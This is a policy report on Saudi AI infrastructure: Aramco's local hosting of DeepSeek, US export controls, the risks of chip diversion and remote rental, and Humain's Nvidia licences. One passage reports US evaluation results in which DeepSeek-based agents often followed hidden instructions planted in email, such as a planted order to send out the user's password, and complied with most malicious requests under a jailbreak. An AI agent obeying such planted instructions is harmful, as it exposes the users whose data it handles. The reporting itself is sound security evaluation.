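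If the engineer uses DeepSeek's own app, the answer might be much the same, but DeepSeek's servers would also receive a copy of the refinery's maintenance report. Under its privacy policy, the company collects what users type and upload, along with details of their device and internet address, and stores it all in China. Chinese authorities can demand that data under Chinese law.

A Saudi company runs the servers that host DeepSeek's model in Dammam, whereas Huawei runs the servers for its cloud in Riyadh. Aramco Digital's arrangement is therefore safer for keeping secrets from China, even though the model's Chinese name attracts more attention.

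The protection depends on how Aramco Digital set up the system. Weights are only a long list of numbers and can't send messages by themselves, but the software around them can. For example, if the operator lets the model search the web, parts of the engineer's question may be sent outside the company as search terms. Some models also come with code that the operator has to run along with the weights, and a careful operator would inspect it first. Cutting the server off from the internet would deal with most of these risks but make the assistant less useful.

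### What local hosting leaves in place

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found several weaknesses in the DeepSeek models that come from their weights and so would be present wherever the models ran, including in Dammam.

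The most relevant finding for a company like Aramco concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent that sorts a company's email has to read messages from strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction in one of them, such as an order to send the user's password to an outside address, and a badly defended agent will follow it. In CAISI's simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. R1-0528, an updated version of R1, was the most secure of the DeepSeek models CAISI tested.

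CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. In a separate test of political content, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That would matter little to an engineer asking about pumps, but more to a ministry using the model to answer the public's questions about world affairs.

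CAISI has an interest in these results because it belongs to the department that licenses American chips, and the US government wants other countries to choose American AI. It would therefore be worth having other laboratories repeat the tests, which they can do because the weights are public. But gaps as wide as 94% against 8% shouldn't be dismissed just because CAISI has an interest in them.

The results don't necessarily apply to the Dammam deployment, though. DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, three months after the Saudi announcement, so Aramco Digital must have started with a different model. If that was the original R1, it was probably no safer, since CAISI also tested the original and found the update more secure. Aramco Digital may since have replaced the model, trained it further or added filters that block suspicious instructions.

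The harm the weaknesses can cause also depends on what the operator allows the model to do. A hidden instruction can make a chatbot with no access to other systems give a bad answer, but it could do far more damage if Aramco Digital had connected the model to a customer's email or an industrial plant's controls.

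## What Washington feared and what Saudi Arabia promised

American officials feared that China could benefit from chips sold to Saudi Arabia in two ways. Someone could physically move the chips from the approved buyer to a prohibited one (diversion), or a Chinese customer could use them over the internet while they stayed in Saudi Arabia (remote access). Both fears were central to the May 2025 negotiations, according to unnamed sources in *US to boost Saudi AI chip access even as China issues linger*, a Bloomberg story published by Gulf News.

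### Moving the chips and renting them

A Saudi buyer could divert Nvidia servers simply by reselling them to a middleman, who would ship them to Shenzhen under a false label. The chips could also reach a Chinese company without leaving Riyadh, because Huawei, which is on the Entity List, runs a cloud there.

Remote access would let a Chinese AI company use advanced chips abroad when it can't buy enough at home. Suppose it rents 2,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh for two months through a subsidiary in Singapore. (DeepSeek reported using about that many chips, of a weaker type, for about that long to train V3, the model on which it built R1.) The company's engineers upload their data and code from China, train a model on the chips, and download the finished weights. A model the size of R1 would take about ten minutes to download over a fast commercial connection. The chips never leave Riyadh, so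 an inspector there would find none missing.

Export law is harder to apply to this than to smuggling, because it mainly covers goods that change hands or cross borders. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know their chips will train a model for Chinese weapons programmes or military intelligence. A company training an ordinary chatbot could argue that the warning doesn't apply to it.

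Humain's business also depends on foreign customers. Only about 1% of its customers for AI processing were in the kingdom in August 2025, according to Semafor. Washington therefore can't treat a foreign company logging in to a Saudi data centre as a warning sign in itself.

The main safeguards against diversion are inspections and an inventory. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, argued in May 2025 that it would be enough to "send someone to a data center and count the server racks", according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Nvidia usually sells its GB300 chips in racks of 72, so the 35,000 that Humain later got permission to buy would fill about 490 racks. An inspector could easily count those, but would also need to check serial numbers, because a dishonest owner could leave the racks in place and swap the chips inside.

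Chips could also report their own location. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced that month would require this for advanced chips, and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner proposes a way to do it. A computer at a known site would contact the chip, which would identify itself with a secret key that Nvidia builds in. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would prove the chip was less than 300 kilometres away.

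None of these checks would catch the Chinese company renting chips in Riyadh through its Singaporean subsidiary. To detect this, the data centre would have to find out who owns the subsidiary and report what its customers do with the chips. Usage reports can help distinguish training a model from running a chatbot, even if the operator never sees a customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' waking hours.

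Customer checks get harder when the customer is a cloud company. Together AI, an American start-up that rents out computing, agreed to take 250 megawatts of power and 120,000 chips in a Saudi data centre from Humain, according to Business Report's *The data center crunch is pushing AI companies to look abroad*. Humain can easily identify Together AI, but Together AI's customers will use the chips, so any rule against Chinese users has to apply to resellers as well.

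### How much the Chinese ties matter

Huawei's Riyadh cloud makes diversion more convenient because it gives a prohibited company buildings, engineers and customers in the same city as the American chips, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tried it. Huawei equipment inside a data centre with American chips would pose a different problem, because a compromised network switch could let an outsider copy model weights or customers' data without renting anything.

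The Zhipu investment has little to do with either route. A shareholding of about 1% gives Zhipu no right to Aramco's chips, and Zhipu could try to rent computing in Riyadh whether or not a Saudi fund owned its shares. The concern is the money Zhipu receives. *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, argues that limiting Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chips should be a top priority, because billions of dollars from sovereign funds could speed up China's progress. Prosperity7's $30 million is a very small part of that problem.

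When Aramco runs DeepSeek's published weights in Dammam, DeepSeek doesn't get the use of any chips. Techreport's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Ambitions Sandwiched Between US and China* treats the deployment as evidence against Saudi assurances that Chinese companies won't use the country's new data centres. This confuses using a Chinese model with serving a Chinese customer, and it blames Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data centre builder, for something Aramco did. Techreport adds that Aramco's chief executive, Amin Nasser, credited DeepSeek with lowering costs. If so, the model is more useful to Aramco than its early announcements suggested, which matters for Chinese influence but not for control of the chips.

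### The talks from 2024 to May 2025

American pressure on Saudi Arabia began well before Humain existed. On 8 May 2024, The Japan Times (2024) carried a Bloomberg interview with Amit Midha, chief executive of Alat, an investment firm that PIF had backed with $100 billion to develop chip and AI technology. Midha said the United States had so far asked for manufacturing and supply chains to be kept "completely separate". He said "we will divest" if partnerships with China became a problem for the United States.

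The offer was conditional and came from a single fund. By the end of the month, the Financial Times had reported that another state-backed fund, Prosperity7, was investing in Zhipu. A person close to Prosperity7 told the newspaper that the Saudis "don't want Silicon Valley dominating this industry", according to Al-Monitor's *US reportedly slows AI chip exports to Mideast*. The offer was still useful to Washington because it showed that at least one Saudi fund valued American technology above its Chinese partnerships.

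The day after the Zhipu story, Bloomberg reported that American officials had slowed licences for large AI chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. The review was already under way when the Zhipu story appeared, so the story did not prompt it.

Saudi officials then negotiated with the Biden administration over a bilateral accord. In September 2024 Semafor reported that Washington was close to approving Nvidia's H200 chips for the kingdom. According to Zawya, Semafor's sources said that Saudi Arabia had limited its dealings with Chinese firms but was keeping the option of returning to them if the United States cut off access to its best chips. The Saudis abandoned the talks without an accord after Donald Trump won the November election, presumably expecting better terms from his administration.

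By the time Trump arrived in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the two governments had a preliminary agreement to give Saudi Arabia more chips but were still arguing over important details. One proposal would have let the US government control access to data centres that use American chips. It wasn't clear whom Washington would admit or on what conditions. If "access" included logging in from abroad, the proposal could have addressed both chip diversion and remote access, but it would also have given a foreign government a veto over Humain's customers.

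The negotiators also discussed data embassies, which are data centres located in one country but subject to the law of another. Estonia, for example, keeps government systems abroad under such an arrangement. A company storing records in a data embassy near Riyadh might answer to its own country's courts instead of Saudi ones, which would make the kingdom more attractive to foreign customers. A Saudi draft law set out the idea without mentioning the American deal.

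EnterpriseAM explains that data embassies would need special agreements between governments because it's uncertain whether the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, covers data centres. Data embassies would also do little about China's access to chips, because they only settle which country's law governs the data. Someone would still have to check who is renting the processors, and if Saudi inspectors lost their authority inside a data embassy, the foreign government would have to do it.

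The accord contained general language barring Chinese firms from using the chips, but some senior American officials wanted legally binding terms before any announcement. A Saudi suggestion to install American chips in buildings that contained Huawei hardware, though not Huawei's AI chips, also alarmed them. The American delegation rejected the suggestion at the meeting. Sacks later proposed that the team at least evaluate it, according to NDTV, and colleagues disagreed about whether his proposal was a sensible technical question or showed disregard for the risk. The final accord did not include the Saudi suggestion.

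### Separate data centres and other assurances

Riyadh also reportedly offered to do nearly the opposite and keep Chinese-made chips in separate data centres from American ones. Techreport attributes this to unnamed sources and notes that no official has confirmed it. The claim probably came from a New York Times feature about the kingdom's data centres, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Saudis chase AI crown* (2025). That feature covers the same projects and the same pull between American and Chinese suppliers, but Techreport doesn't credit it, so the connection is a guess. The proposal is best treated as a single report from anonymous sources.

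It's plausible, though, because American officials had asked Alat for a similar separation of supply chains in 2024. Separate buildings would keep Chinese hardware away from American chips and the data on them. They wouldn't stop a Chinese customer from renting the American chips, and the Saudi owner of the Chinese chips would still face the legal risk the Commerce Department described in its guidance on Ascend.

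The clearest Saudi promise came from Humain. In an interview that Bloomberg published on 29 October 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, was confident that Washington would approve the company's chips because it had given American officials detailed guarantees. One was that it wouldn't buy Huawei equipment. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said. The other guarantees aren't public.

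Humain and DataVolt also insisted in 2025 that Chinese companies wouldn't use their data centres, according to Techreport. This would be a more valuable promise than Amin's because it directly concerns remote access, but it's less well documented. Techreport gives no names, dates or exact words, so it isn't clear whether the companies meant to exclude a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm, or a Chinese customer of an American reseller.

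In September 2026, DataVolt's chief executive, Rajit Nanda, went further than Amin by ruling out every Chinese supplier. "My infrastructure will not use Chinese components, Chinese supply chain, and Chinese technology," he told Semafor in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). DataVolt and Humain are developing a data centre in NEOM, a new city in the northwest, and plan to sell all of its computing abroad. Nanda's promise does not rule out Chinese customers.

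Amin's promise in that interview not to buy Huawei equipment applied only to Humain. It didn't cover the ministries, the telecom operators or Aramco, which bought 49% of Humain a year later. A ministry can rent Huawei's cloud, and stc can house it, without breaking the promise. The promise also may not cover any Huawei equipment among the computing assets that Aramco is contributing to Humain as part of its purchase.

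The promise also covers equipment, not models, so Humain could commission the humain-m3 model from MiniMax without violating the promise. The exact terms for Chinese users would determine whether MiniMax could train such a model on Humain's American chips. MiniMax would be working on Humain's behalf rather than as an ordinary customer, but it would still be a Chinese company using the chips.

### The November 2025 approval and later deliveries

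On 19 November 2025, three weeks after Amin's interview, the US Commerce Department approved Nvidia chip sales to Humain and the Emirati company G42. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The GB300 was part of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip generation at the time. The approval followed an AI partnership agreement between the American and Saudi governments, which haven't announced its details.

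The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* described the conditions only as "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that both companies had to meet. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. The wording doesn't make clear whether officials had finished writing the conditions when they announced the approval.

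The public record doesn't show who inspects Humain's data centres, how often, or whether the inspectors check serial numbers. It also doesn't show which customers Humain has to refuse, how far the rules extend to resellers, what happens after a violation, or whether Amin's promise about Huawei is a condition of the licence. A month earlier, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed the terms observers expected: logs, audits, American inspection rights, and a ban on Chinese technology and personnel. Together these would cover both diversion and remote access fairly well. Nobody has published the licence, so it isn't clear whether it includes them.

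More is known about the Emirati precedent. When Microsoft invested in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an agreement requiring G42 to screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. The agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, and a joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. Its text is also unpublished, but Chavez reconstructed these terms from public statements and found no equivalent for Humain.

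Even supporters of the sales wanted more openness. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman called on the Commerce Department to publish its requirements so that chipmakers and data centre operators could plan around them. Publication would also let outsiders judge whether the conditions are as rigorous as the department claims. The department could still withhold details such as inspection schedules, which could help anyone trying to evade inspections, but that concern hardly applies to its definition of a Chinese customer.

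Humain received its first Nvidia chips before the end of 2025. Amin wanted them running by the new year, according to Young's *Saudi PIF-backed HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*. By the end of August 2026, AMD's processors were also serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Because the approval covers the "equivalent" of 35,000 GB300s, the AMD chips may count towards the same limit.

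In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts of computing, including 50 for an American customer it didn't name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Soliman estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 84 megawatts would need about 42,000. This expansion alone would probably exceed the 2025 approval, and the Together AI deal would need more than three times as many chips as it allowed. Humain must either have received further licences since then or be counting on getting them.

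The UAE has moved ahead of Saudi Arabia in access to American chips. In July 2026 Washington let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, obtain advanced chips without a licence, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The Commerce Department cited the country's help against Iran, as well as trade and investment. Saudi officials could reasonably conclude that relaxed controls depend as much on the wider alliance as on how well a company guards its chips. The rules may change again for Saudi Arabia too, since the department finalised a new AI export rule in November, according to Combs (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*.

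### Whether the United States should sell

Sacks and other supporters argue that a country with money and AI ambitions will buy chips from someone. If Washington refuses to sell, the buyer will turn to Huawei, and the United States will lose both the sale and any influence over how the data centre operates. If Washington sells with security terms, the buyer has a reason to keep Chinese technology out. The promises from Humain and DataVolt are evidence for this, because neither company had much other reason to publicly rule out cheaper Chinese suppliers.

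Officials in both the Trump and Biden administrations have replied that the American lead is large enough to demand much more, and Huawei's small offers to Saudi buyers in 2025 suggest they were right at the time. Asia Times relayed a claim in Chinese media that Ascend already had 30% of the Saudi market that May, mainly because of a project in NEOM. The claim would support Sacks if true, but it would need a named buyer to be convincing, and it fits poorly with Bloomberg's report that in July Huawei still hadn't closed the sales it was pursuing.

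Critics doubt that Washington can enforce its terms. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that such deals could "siphon advanced U.S. technology to China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE Saudi Arabia* (2025). Chavez points out that no single American agency monitors how foreign data centres use exported chips, so officials may learn of a violation only after the damage is done. A site can also grow by a few thousand chips or one building at a time until it no longer resembles the project officials approved. Chavez worries most about Humain's own Nvidia data centres, because a Saudi company both owns and runs them, whereas Amazon will operate the cloud in its joint project with Humain.

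Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offer a partial answer. AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer that cheats risks losing the next generation. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes how heavily the region's AI plans depend on Nvidia, so this threat should carry weight there. But it works only if Washington finds out about the cheating and is willing to act. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had offered a combined $2.4 trillion of investment in the United States by May 2025, which would make any administration slower to punish them.

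Washington has also weakened its own argument about diversion. It approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Chinese companies that can buy chips legally have less reason to smuggle them from Saudi Arabia. Still, licences let American officials choose which chips go to which Chinese buyers, and diversion bypasses that control. The safeguards remain worthwhile for any chip that Washington won't sell to China directly.

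Another objection, which Leber shares, is that Saudi Arabia will never really choose between the United States and China. The analyst Jimmy Goodrich predicted in Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) that the Gulf states are "always going to be hedging their bets". But a Saudi company can buy a Chinese model and still guard its American chips properly, so hedging is more a reason to set precise terms than to refuse every sale.

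Goodrich was also concerned about how much computing power would end up abroad, whoever used it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips manageable but thought that more than about 400,000 H100s' worth within two years would put a Gulf company on course to build frontier data centres. By their conversion rate for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, Humain's 35,000 chips equal roughly 90,000 H100s. The company plans to get up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years, which would equal about 1.5 million H100s, though Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025) notes that some of them will be in the United States. The first approval is therefore much easier to defend than the full plan.
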